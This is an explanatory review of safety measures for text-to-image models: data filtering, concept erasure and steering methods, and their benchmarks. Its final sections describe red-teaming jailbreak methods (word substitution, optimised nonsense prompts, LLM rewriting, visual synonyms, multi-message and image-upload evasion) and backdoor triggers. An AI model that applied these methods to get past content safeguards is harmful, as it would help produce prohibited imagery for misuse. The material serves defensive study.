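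Comparisons between released models cannot isolate the effect of the training data, because the text encoder and much else also changed. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that the average share of unsafe pictures fell from 20.9% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 14.4% in version 2.1 and 11.3% in SDXL, whose training data Stability AI has not disclosed. They counted unsafe pictures with the Stable Diffusion checker, which checks only for sexual content.

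### A controlled test

Friedrich and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the training data. Cleaner data made the model safer, but 16.6% of its output was still unsafe when the data contained no unsafe images. Safety improved only on prompts that sought unsafe images. On harmless prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe images, so ordinary users would hardly notice whether a developer had filtered the data.

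The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. When the researchers mixed 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of about 8 million, 20.6% of the output was unsafe, compared with 26.2% when they mixed the same 96,000 into a collection of 1 million.

Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to the share of unsafe training pictures. A model probably needs examples to draw a naked body well, but it can compose a humiliating scene from ordinary people and objects.

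The "clean" data behind the 16.6% figure may have contained unsafe pictures that the labelling model missed, so Friedrich and colleagues discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, another 14.7% of the collection. Even so, 13.6% of the new model's images were unsafe. Using AI-generated training pictures could also have affected the result, but when they used 1.5 million filtered pictures from the web instead, the figure rose to 23.1%. Their best explanation is that the model combines safe things it has learned into unsafe pictures.

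When Friedrich and colleagues removed unsafe pictures from their training data, image quality did not measurably change, whereas users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 noticed a decline. This may be because Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of their original collection, while Stability AI's strict cut-off removed a large share of its pictures of people.

The same team also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year, with hate and self-harm rising fastest and nudity staying flat. This would be consistent with developers filtering sexual content and little else, but newer models are also better at drawing whatever a prompt describes, which could also explain the rise.

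### What developers filter now

Developers disclose too little about how they filter training data to show how well it works. According to OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the company filters training data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors. The card doesn't include the share of images removed, the thresholds or any comparison with an unfiltered model. OpenAI gave far more detail about DALL·E 2.

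In their child safety guidance, the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human advise developers to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow this guidance. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the pictures of children would work in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

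Researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the pictures with a child, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. Used as a filter, it removed more than a quarter of a dataset of 2.3 million pictures and still missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children.

For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless substitute for the forbidden combination: a child wearing glasses. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

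$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to reach a 95% chance of producing the combination, or a success rate of roughly 22% per attempt. Filtering made the combination harder to obtain, and the people in the pictures looked several years older, but the models could still produce it easily. The researchers acknowledge that glasses are an imperfect substitute, so these numbers do not apply directly to abuse images.

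The filter also changed pictures of other subjects. Women looked older when the prompt was "mother", and one of the two filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playground pictures in its training data had contained children. In its GLIDE experiments, OpenAI went further and trained a model without any pictures of people. The developers could not get it to draw a person, but few users would want such a model.

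### Teaching the model afterwards

Better detectors would help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but they would not protect an open-weight model, which users can fine-tune on the removed material. Creţu and colleagues showed this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's training data could not have included the character, just as if a perfect filter had removed every picture of it. Neither its name nor 20 detailed descriptions produced a recognisable Sprigatito. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses.

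This experiment supports part of the original argument but undermines the rest. The model couldn't generate content that was missing from its training data, but a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to teach it to. Fine-tuning also nearly eliminated the effect of the child filter.

Mostaque had made the same point in 2022 to reassure his critics, telling them they could fine-tune adult content back into Stable Diffusion 2. OpenAI filtered aggressively because adding knowledge to a model is easier than removing it. This also means that filtering cannot secure a published model, since users can add the knowledge back.

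Filtering still has some value when later training has an innocent purpose. Friedrich and colleagues found that the model with the cleanest original data was 9.8 percentage points safer than the one with the most unsafe data, and still 6.9 points safer after both were fine-tuned on safe, attractive pictures. Creţu and colleagues set a much higher standard for resisting deliberate misuse, under which restoring the missing ability should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

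## Suppressing unsafe concepts inside the model

A developer who can't retrain a model from scratch on cleaner data can still suppress an unsafe concept in the finished model, either by steering the denoising steps away from it or by changing the weights. Because these methods act while the model generates the image, the user usually gets a harmless image instead of a refusal.

Methods that suppress unsafe concepts inside the model can also catch harm when the prompt contains nothing for a filter to block. *Safe Latent Diffusion* tested Stable Diffusion with prompts that combined a nationality with the word "body", such as "Japanese body". On average across 50 countries, 35% of the images contained explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was more than 75%.

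### Steering during sampling

The cheapest method is the negative prompt, which replaces the blank prompt in the guidance formula with a description of what the developer wants to avoid:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + s \cdot (\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

Each step now moves the picture towards the prompt and away from the unwanted concept. The network still makes two estimates per step, so generation takes no longer. But the change affects every point of every picture, including pictures that would not have shown the concept.

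Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, tries to act only where it is needed. It keeps the blank estimate and adds a third one, $\epsilon_S$, for a text *S* that describes everything the developer wants to avoid. The default text has 20 words and phrases, covering subjects from violence to theft. The program then subtracts a safety term γ from the guidance:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + s \cdot (\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}} - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu \cdot (\epsilon_S - \epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

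The factor μ sets how much of the safety term to apply at each point of the grid:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; |s_S \cdot (\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_S)|) & \text{if } \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here λ is a threshold, for which the paper recommends a value between 0 and 0.03, and $s_S$ is a safety scale between 100 and 3,000. (The published formula has "max" where this one has "min", but the paper's text describes a factor capped at 1.)

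The earlier guidance example had a blank estimate of 0.20, a prompt estimate of 0.30 and a guidance scale of 7.5, which gave 0.95. The table adds an estimate for the unwanted concept at two points, with λ = 0.01 and $s_S$ = 1,000.

| Estimate for the unwanted concept | No safeguard | Negative prompt | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.295 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.250 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

At the first point, the prompt and the concept steer the image in almost the same direction, and both SLD and the negative prompt cancel most of the guidance. At the second, the prompt's estimate exceeds the concept's by more than the threshold, so SLD leaves the guidance unchanged, while the negative prompt still changes it by a third.

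SLD has two more controls. During a warm-up period it applies no safety term, so the first steps can set the picture's composition. After that, a momentum term adds a running average of earlier corrections, which speeds up the change at points that SLD keeps pushing in the same direction. The safeguard's four strengths use different values for these parameters. The third estimate increases the network's computation at each step by roughly half.

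SLD depends on the model having learned the concepts it should avoid. A network trained without images of nudity has no useful estimate for the word, so SLD gains little from cleaned training data and may work less well with it.

*When Safety Collides* investigates another problem: when the list of forbidden subjects is long, the directions for steering away from different categories can conflict. Suppose the direction away from one category is (1, 0) and the direction away from another is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average, (0.2, 0.4), moves the picture only a fifth as far from each category as that category's own direction would. The paper adapts the guidance to the conflict. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) instead adjusts the strength of negative guidance according to the evidence that the concept is present.

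### Editing the weights

Steering code is easy to delete, so concept erasure puts the change into the weights instead.

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method from the 2023 paper *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It trains the model to give, without any steering, the estimate it would have given if guided away from the concept. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original weights, θ\*, and adjusts a second set, θ, to minimise

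$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \left\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \left( \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta \, [\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)] \right) \right\|^2$$

averaged over many examples. In this formula $x_t$ is a partly denoised picture at step *t*, *c* is the text naming the concept, and η is the strength of the erasure. An estimate without *c* is the blank one. With the numbers used above and η = 1, the frozen copy estimates 0.20 for the blank and 0.30 for the concept, so the new weights learn to answer 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If somebody later asks for the concept at a guidance scale of 7.5, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55. That is exactly as far below the blank estimate as 0.95 was above it.

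ESD needs no collected pictures of the concept, because the frozen model produces the partly denoised examples. The developer must choose which layers to train. Training only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the network, mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits removing an artist's style. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't name it, so the ESD paper trained the other layers to remove it.

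Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, came out in 2024 from a team that included three of ESD's four authors. It replaces training with a calculation. In each cross-attention layer, a matrix *W* converts a text vector *c* into values that the network uses to draw. UCE looks for a new matrix that treats the concepts in a set *E* as harmless while leaving those in a set *P* as they were:

$$\min_W \; \sum_{c_i \in E} \| W c_i - v_i \|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \| W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \|^2$$

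The target $v_i$ is what the old matrix produces for a harmless substitute, such as a blank prompt. This is a least-squares problem, the kind used to fit a line through points, and it has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big( \sum_{E} v_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^\top \Big) \Big( \sum_{E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top \Big)^{-1}$$

A small example shows how such an edit can damage other concepts. Suppose each text vector has two entries, with "nude" at (1, 0), "beach" at (0, 1) and "swimsuit" at (1, 1), and *W* is the single row (5, 3). The developer wants to lower the output for "nude" from 5 to 1.

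| | Old output | After the edit, preserving "swimsuit" | After the edit, preserving "swimsuit" and "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nude" | 5 | 1 | 2.33 |
| "swimsuit" | 8 | 8 | 6.67 |
| "beach" | 3 | 7 | 4.33 |

If the developer preserves only "swimsuit", the edit removes "nude" and keeps "swimsuit" perfectly, but it ruins the unlisted word "beach". Preserving "beach" as well spreads the error over all three words, and some of "nude" survives. Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, which leaves much more room to separate concepts, but related concepts still interfere with each other.

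Several later methods try to improve on this. SPEED restricts the edit to directions that hardly affect the preserved concepts. RECE starts from UCE's solution, calculates a text vector that would bring the concept back in the edited model, erases that too, and repeats. MACE, designed to erase many concepts at once, combines a closed-form edit with a small trained module for each concept and then merges the modules. TRCE first edits how the model processes text, then trains the denoising so that the early steps lead towards a safe picture even if some of the unsafe meaning remains after the text edit.

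### Learning from pairs of pictures

ESD and UCE require a name for the concept they erase, whereas SafetyDPO (2024) uses example images. Its training set contains an unsafe image and a safe one for each harmful prompt, and the model learns to favour the safe one. The method adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

A language model can calculate how probable an answer is, but a diffusion model can't easily do this for a picture. The size of its mistakes serves as a substitute. The program adds known noise ε to a picture and measures how well the model in training estimates that noise, compared with a frozen reference copy:

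$$d = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

A negative *d* means that the model has become better than the reference at reconstructing this picture. Training then minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,(d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{unsafe}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where β sets how strongly a given difference counts. Before training both values of *d* are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the error on the safe picture falls by 0.1 and the error on the unsafe one rises by 0.1, then with β = 10 the loss drops to 0.13. Only the difference matters, so a model can also lower its loss by getting worse at both pictures, as long as it gets worse faster at the unsafe one. SafetyDPO trains a separate small set of weights for each kind of harm and merges them afterwards.

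### Add-ons that leave the generator alone

Every change to the weights risks damaging something else, because a network stores related concepts in overlapping ways. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, call the resulting loss of quality a "safety tax". Their alternative, SafePatch, freezes the generator and adds the output of a second network to its noise estimate:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_p) + S_\phi(z_t, t, c_p, s)$$

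In this equation, $z_t$ is the noisy grid, $c_p$ is the prompt's vectors, $S_\phi$ is the patch, and *s* is a short instruction that a language model writes, such as "Add clothes to the person". The patch begins as a copy of the half of the generator that analyses the noisy grid. Its connections to the generator start at zero, so at first it changes nothing.

The training data pair each unsafe prompt with a safe picture that keeps everything else the prompt asked for. The researchers used a language model to make each prompt safe with as few changes as possible, then ran the new version through the same generator. Classifiers, a vision-language model and human reviewers then discarded bad matches. During training, the generator receives the unsafe prompt and a noisy version of the safe picture, so its estimate of the noise is wrong, and the patch learns to correct it. If the true noise is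 0.12 and the generator estimates 0.30, the patch should add −0.18. For ordinary photographs with their own captions, the generator's estimate is already about right, so the patch learns to add almost nothing.

SafePatch reduced the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 27% to 7% on I2P, the prompt set released with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). SafeGen, a fine-tuning method, came closest at 11%, while SLD reached 12% and ESD 20%. SafePatch's lead is therefore smaller than the paper's introduction suggests, where all the competing methods are put at around 20%. SafePatch also makes the system larger and adds computation for every image, even when there is nothing to correct.

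A cheaper add-on works on the prompt's vectors before they reach the generator. Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, trained a small classifier to find unsafe words and phrases, and a matrix *W* to turn their vectors into those of safe counterparts, such as "saved" for "killed". The system blends the old vector *e* with the new one:

$$e' = \rho\, W e + (1 - \rho)\, e$$

With ρ = 0 nothing changes, and with ρ = 1 the replacement is complete. A single matrix handles every kind of harm, so an operator can't use it to reduce violent imagery without also affecting artistic nudes.

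### Measuring damage to ordinary pictures

A model that drew only grey squares would never produce an unsafe image, so researchers report the quality of harmless images, usually as two numbers, alongside the rate of unsafe ones.

The CLIP score measures how well pictures still match their prompts. It is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of each prompt and its picture, generally multiplied by 100. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 31. *Patronus* (2025) points out that a high score is desirable only for harmless prompts, since a safe model's pictures should not match unsafe ones.

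FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole collections of pictures. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into a vector, and the program calculates the mean *m* and the covariance matrix *C* of the vectors in each collection:

$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left( C_1 + C_2 - 2\,(C_1 C_2)^{1/2} \right)$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each vector had only one entry, FID would be the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two collections with means 5 and 7 and standard deviations 2 and 3 would then have an FID of 4 + 1 = 5. Lower is better, and identical collections score 0.

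A low FID means different things depending on which images the generated pictures are compared with. *DTVI* (2026) compares a model's pictures before and after adding the safeguard, which measures how much the safeguard changed them, for better or worse. Meng and colleagues compare generated pictures with real photographs, which measures realism. The unmodified model scored 25.22, SafePatch 24.90 and ESD 24.58, so ESD, which edits the model's weights, produced more realistic pictures than the original model by this measure. ESD did worse on CLIP score, which fell from 31.28 to 30.41, while SafePatch scored 31.46. SLD's FID ranged from 26.68 at its weakest setting to 36.46 at its strongest.

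Both numbers are averages over everyday scenes, mostly from the COCO collection of captioned photographs, so they can hide damage that affects only some prompts. A 2.6-point fall in CLIP score could mean that every picture matches its prompt slightly less well, or that one picture in six has dropped from 31 to 15 and has little to do with its prompt. A model that can no longer draw breastfeeding or a surgical wound could still score as well as before on scenes of kitchens and buses.

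### Nine methods on one model

Most researchers compare their own method with a few others under conditions they choose. Zhang and colleagues ran nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for T2I-RiskyPrompt, the benchmark with 14 subcategories of risk. They generated two pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as unsafe if either picture contained the risky elements that people had recorded for that prompt. They measured FID against the original model's pictures for 3,000 harmless prompts. The four columns after the method give unsafe rates in percent. SAFREE, one of the steering methods, works on both the prompt's vectors and the denoising.

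| | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal acts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 | – | 30.97 |
| Negative prompt | 85.9 | 24.5 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 15.82 | 29.83 |
| SLD | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 | 14.90 | 29.99 |
| SAFREE | 87.9 | 23.2 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 17.58 | 29.99 |
| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| RECE | 39.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 23.05 | 28.35 |
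| SPEED | 67.0 | 36.4 | 79.9 | 51.1 | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 15.82 | 30.00 |
| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 | 12.11 | 30.48 |

The three steering methods cut violence by two thirds or more but barely reduced pornography. In the SafePatch experiments, however, SLD cut the unsafe rate for sexual prompts from 23% to 10%, probably because I2P prompts seldom ask for anything explicit. SLD can suppress nudity that a prompt only hints at, but it fails when the prompt is explicit.

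Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger protection typically lowers image quality. The clearest case is RECE, which is essentially UCE repeated. The extra rounds reduced the pornography rate from 61.8% to 39.9%, but FID worsened from 16.60 to 23.05 and the CLIP score fell by 1.3. MACE had the lowest unsafe rate in three of the four categories but by far the most damaged pictures.

The trade-off between safety and image quality is much weaker across different methods. Negative prompts and SafetyDPO have the same FID, but their average unsafe rates over the four categories are 50% and 32%. TRCE produces the least pornography and has the best FID and CLIP score in the table, but it does worse than six other methods on illegal acts.

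TRCE's result needs some caution. Four of its authors also worked on T2I-RiskyPrompt, and the quality measurements use the set of harmless prompts from the TRCE paper. For TRCE and SafetyDPO, the researchers used finished weights released by the methods' developers, whereas the steering and closed-form methods were given only ten keywords for each kind of harm, which is a poor way to describe a category like "disturbing". All the unsafe rates may also be a little low, because the automatic judge recognised 91.8% of risky pictures in a separate test and looked only for the elements recorded for each prompt. If a safeguard turned an explicit scene into a suggestive one, the judge could count it as safe.

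Results were different for other subjects. Without a safeguard, political figures appeared in response to 91.4% of the prompts. MACE reduced that rate to 0.5%, TRCE to 5.9% and SPEED to 20.1%, and SPEED hardly changed ordinary pictures (an FID of 11.17). A politician has a name and one face, which makes an easy target for a method that edits the model's response to words. Cartoon characters were harder to suppress. TRCE reduced their rate from 82.6% to 15.7%, but SPEED left it at 85.4%. UCE left it at 54.5%, even though it changed ordinary pictures more than any other method did in any of the tests (an FID of 50.17). RECE and SafetyDPO failed during training on both subjects and produced no usable model. A developer would therefore need to choose a method for each kind of content, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

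### Whether erasure removes a concept or hides it

Critics argue that the term "erasure" is misleading because the model can still draw the concept and has only stopped responding to the usual prompts for it. Testers have repeatedly recovered supposedly erased concepts from edited models.

The objectives give grounds for this suspicion. UCE changes only the matrices that process the text. The layers that turn their outputs into skin, fabric or blood stay the same, so any input that produces the old outputs should produce the old picture. ESD changes deeper parts of the network, but its loss still concerns what the model does when given *c*. It does not test whether the model still produces the concept from a different text or from a half-finished picture that already contains it.

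Adversarially trained erasure is the main reply. Instead of erasing one fixed text, the developer searches for the input that best brings the concept back and trains against that:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{c'} \; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c')$$

The inner step looks for the input *c'* on which the erasure fails worst, and the outer step changes the weights θ to repair that failure. RECE is a fast version that calculates each new *c'* directly. In the T2I-RiskyPrompt comparison, it left about a third less pornography than UCE, with the loss in quality described above. This approach makes the concept harder to reach without necessarily deleting it. The search covers only the kinds of input the developer thought to include, and the repair may not cover inputs the search missed.

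In 2025, Meng and colleagues tested several safeguards with prompts that an attack method had optimised to get past them. ESD cut the unsafe rate from 81% to 21% for nudity, but only from 96% to 86% for violence. The ESD model had probably erased only nudity, since it also did little about violence on the ordinary I2P prompts (26%, compared with 32% without a safeguard). If so, only the nudity result is a fair test, and it shows that ESD's erasure withstands most of the attack but is far from complete.

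SafePatch did better on the same prompts, with 6% for nudity and 24% for violence, even though its frozen generator can still draw everything it could before. Hiding a concept can therefore be safer than trying to delete it if the attacker can only send prompts, which is the situation Meng and colleagues designed SafePatch for. They tested it with attacks that predate it, and an attacker who knew how the patch worked might do better. On another attack, SLD had a lower measured rate than SafePatch (3% against 9%), although a manual check of SafePatch's images found none that were unsafe.

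The distinction matters much more for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can simply detach the patch or retrain an erased model. *Patronus* is meant to defend against such users. But the Sprigatito experiment showed that a model can quickly learn a concept it never had, so successful retraining does not prove that an erased concept was only hidden. A more informative test would compare an erased model with one that never had the concept. If the erased model needs far fewer pictures to learn to draw it well, some of the old knowledge must have survived.

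Current evidence suggests that methods that edit only the model's response to text suppress unsafe concepts rather than delete them. It is still unclear whether methods that also retrain the denoising layers delete the concepts or only hide them. A low rate of unsafe images on ordinary prompts doesn't show which, because either outcome would produce it.

### What carries over to newer models

Nearly all of these comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. *Concept Removal Guidance* still used it in June 2026. Using the same model makes results comparable, but each family of methods relies on some feature of that model.

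Steering needs separate estimates for the prompt and for an empty prompt, which guidance-distilled models no longer make. UCE assumes that every cross-attention layer reads the same fixed text vectors. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the text and image pass through the layers together and alter each other, so a developer has to adapt the calculation. SafePatch copies part of the generator, so it needs retraining for each new one. Meng and colleagues retrained it for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which are both built much like the original model. The unsafe rate on I2P fell from 14.8% to 1.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 12.4% to 0.8% for SDXL.

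*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) applied erasure to distilled models that make a picture in as few as one to four steps. With UCE, NudeNet flagged between 3% and 5% of the pictures from I2P prompts in three model families. These rates were low partly because the prompts drew few unsafe pictures from the models even without a safeguard. They also depend on the detector, since the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 12% to 15% under the same conditions. With five attempts counted per prompt, NudeNet's rate rose to between 9% and 14%.

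Models that generate an image token by token, as GPT-4o does, need a different approach, because they have no noise estimate to steer. Such a model typically picks each piece of the picture from a codebook, a fixed table of vectors that stand for small visual patterns. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) edits that table. The model first generates pictures from a set of prompts and judges for itself which ones are harmful. It then rewrites the prompts behind the harmful ones with as few changes as possible and generates safe versions. The method averages the difference between the two over *n* pairs:

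$$E = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (F_i^{\text{harmful}} - F_i^{\text{safe}})$$

Each *F* lists the codebook vectors of one picture in order. Backgrounds and other harmless features vary from pair to pair and should largely cancel out, so what remains in *E* should represent the harm. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions that account for most of *E*. If *P* is the matrix that projects a vector onto those directions, the edited codebook is in essence

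$$W_{\text{proj}} = W(I - \lambda P)$$

where *W* is the original codebook, *I* leaves a vector unchanged and λ now sets the strength of the removal. If the harmful direction were (1, 0), an entry of (3, 4) would become (0, 4) at full strength.

This removal also damages harmless pictures. On one version of the model Janus, the CLIP score fell from 30.48 to 26.11. A second stage therefore fine-tunes the codebook on safe pictures, discarding any part of each update that points in a harmful direction. This raised the score to 30.19. Over three rounds of the whole cycle, the share of sexual pictures fell from 12.8% to 6.6%, then 4.6%, then 4.1%. Using all 300 pairs at once gave 4.7%. Further rounds brought almost no improvement.

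The edit reduced harmful content but did not eliminate it, although the paper calls the resulting images free from harmful content. On I2P, violence in the smallest Janus model's images fell from 39% to 21% and shocking content from 53% to 32%. Results for five other models were similar. Some of the remainder may be false alarms from Q16, which Meng and colleagues consider overcautious. But a codebook edit is limited in how well it can suppress violence, because codebook entries represent small patches, and a patch of a fist or a kitchen knife looks the same in a fight as in a harmless scene. The model also classifies its own images, so any kind of harm it fails to detect never enters *E*, and the edit does not remove it.

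## Attacks used to test safeguards

A safeguard may block nearly every plain request for a forbidden image and still fail when someone rewords the request. Researchers therefore test safeguards by attacking them, and often call a successful attack a jailbreak. Published attacks differ in what the tester can access, which safeguard they target, and how the request reaches the system. A result for one combination of these may not hold for another.

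### Access, target and channel

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect the picture. A tester who has only a filter's scores can still check whether a change brought the prompt closer to the threshold. Someone using a website usually gets only a picture or a refusal. Papers call attacks that need the weights "white-box" and the others "black-box", but they don't always classify the same attack the same way. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues) lists an attack called Ring-A-Bell as white-box, while *DiSCO* (2026) lists it as black-box, probably because the attack uses a text encoder's vectors but doesn't need the image generator. A tester can also prepare an attack on a public model and then try it on a closed one.

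People who have a model's weights may not need a clever prompt, since they can remove the filters or retrain the model. Truong and colleagues describe a different danger, the backdoor, in which an attacker alters a model so that a hidden trigger in the prompt always produces a picture the attacker chose. If the attacker publishes the altered model, the victims are the people who download it.

Most other attacks change the prompt. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these attacks developed as filters improved. Early ones replaced explicit words with milder or less direct ones, which was enough to get past word lists. SneakyPrompt automates this kind of substitution. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell instead produce partly nonsensical text whose vectors resemble those of an explicit request. DACA uses a language model to rewrite the request as a fluent prompt, which is hard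 to flag from the text alone. Other attacks have recovered concepts that had been erased from models.

The newest attacks, which Huang and colleagues call visual synonym attacks, use prompts that describe something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. One example is PGJ ("perception-guided jailbreak"). The text contains no disguised meaning for a prompt filter to uncover. Huang and colleagues also found that the developing picture inside the model resembles one from a harmless prompt in the early steps and one from an explicit prompt only later. A detector such as CSTI, which takes its last reading at step 15 of 50, may therefore check too early. A safeguard that suppressed everything that looks similar would cause over-blocking. In Huang and colleagues' example, suppressing blood also spoils pictures of ketchup.

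An image filter is a separate target because it checks the finished picture. The 2022 Stable Diffusion checker was easy to evade because unrelated scenery in the picture could lower its similarity scores.

The comparisons below test only single typed prompts, but chat systems also accept requests in other forms. A user can spread a request over several messages that are each acceptable alone. A user can also upload a picture that contains the harmful content and ask for a neutral edit, or include words in the picture that a filter would have blocked in the prompt. A low attack success rate on single typed prompts is not evidence that a system handles these cases well.

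### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce an image judged unsafe. Many papers instead report the share of *requests* for which at least one attempt succeeded. This figure can be far higher because each repeated attempt is another chance to succeed, as in the experiment with children wearing glasses.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from research on language models. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one, but allowed 392 responses per request for its own attack and only one for the older attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with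 the randomness setting turned up. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. The best attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Image generators raise the same problem because each attempt starts from different random noise. Zhang and colleagues generated two pictures per prompt when they compared erasure methods, while Qi and colleagues generated three when they tested safeguards inside the model. If one unsafe picture is enough to count a prompt as unsafe, a rate of 20% per picture would become 36% per prompt with two pictures and 49% with three, even with the same model and prompts.

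The judge's mistakes also affect the result. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{recall} \times \alpha + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose two systems both produce an unsafe result in half of all attempts. The judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system's output, so the measured success rate is 60%. Its recall is 76% and its false positive rate is 16% on the second system's output, so the measured success rate is 46%. The second system looks considerably safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. A researcher can then use those error rates to solve the equation for α and correct the comparison.

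Definitions of attack success also vary, sometimes within a single table. Qi and colleagues count an attack on a filter as successful if the prompt gets through, but an attack on a method that alters the model or its sampling must produce an unsafe picture. On sexual I2P prompts, the attack success rate is 91% for OpenAI's text filter and 32% for the erasure method ESD. The gap exaggerates the filter's weakness because many I2P prompts produce harmless pictures even without a safeguard.

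Counting only prompts that have already passed a check can overstate an attack's success rate. *ART* (2024), a study of harmless-looking prompts, reports that a rival method, Groot, succeeded with 100% of its safe-looking prompts in the sexual category, but there were only two of them. The rate was 6% over all 33 prompts that Groot had written for the category.

An attack can produce an unsafe picture that isn't what the tester wanted, or a picture that gets past every filter because the rewritten prompt no longer asks for anything harmful. Researchers can detect either problem only by comparing the picture with the original request.

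### Attacks and filters under one protocol

Jin and colleagues built JailbreakDiffBench (2025) to compare attacks under the same conditions. They define a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the prompt filter, the model generates prohibited content, the image passes the image filter, a judge finds the image harmful, and it still matches the original request. Their definition of the reported success rate omits the last condition, so it is unclear whether their figures include it.

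They ran five attacks on 400 harmful requests, 50 from each of eight categories. GPT-4o-mini was the prompt filter, MultiHeaded was the image filter and GPT-4o was the judge. The table gives the range of their results over seven image generators. For comparison, the last column shows the results Zhang and colleagues got with T2I-RiskyPrompt, where the same attacks faced only a keyword filter in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

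| Attack | Passed both filters | Success rate | Unsafe rate with a keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 54.0–58.5% | 4.75–8.25% | 10% |
| PGJ | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.0% | 22% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% | 17% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% | 64% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5–0.75% | 0.5–0.75% | – |

DACA and PGJ got past the filters about half the time, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 228 of the 400 DACA prompts passed both filters, but only 33 produced a picture that the judge found harmful. Rewriting the prompts to pass the filters had usually removed the harmful content too. SneakyPrompt got past the filters about one-eighth as often as DACA, but every picture that got through was harmful, so the two attacks produced harmful pictures at about the same rate. Bypass rates alone would therefore overstate DACA's danger relative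 to SneakyPrompt's.

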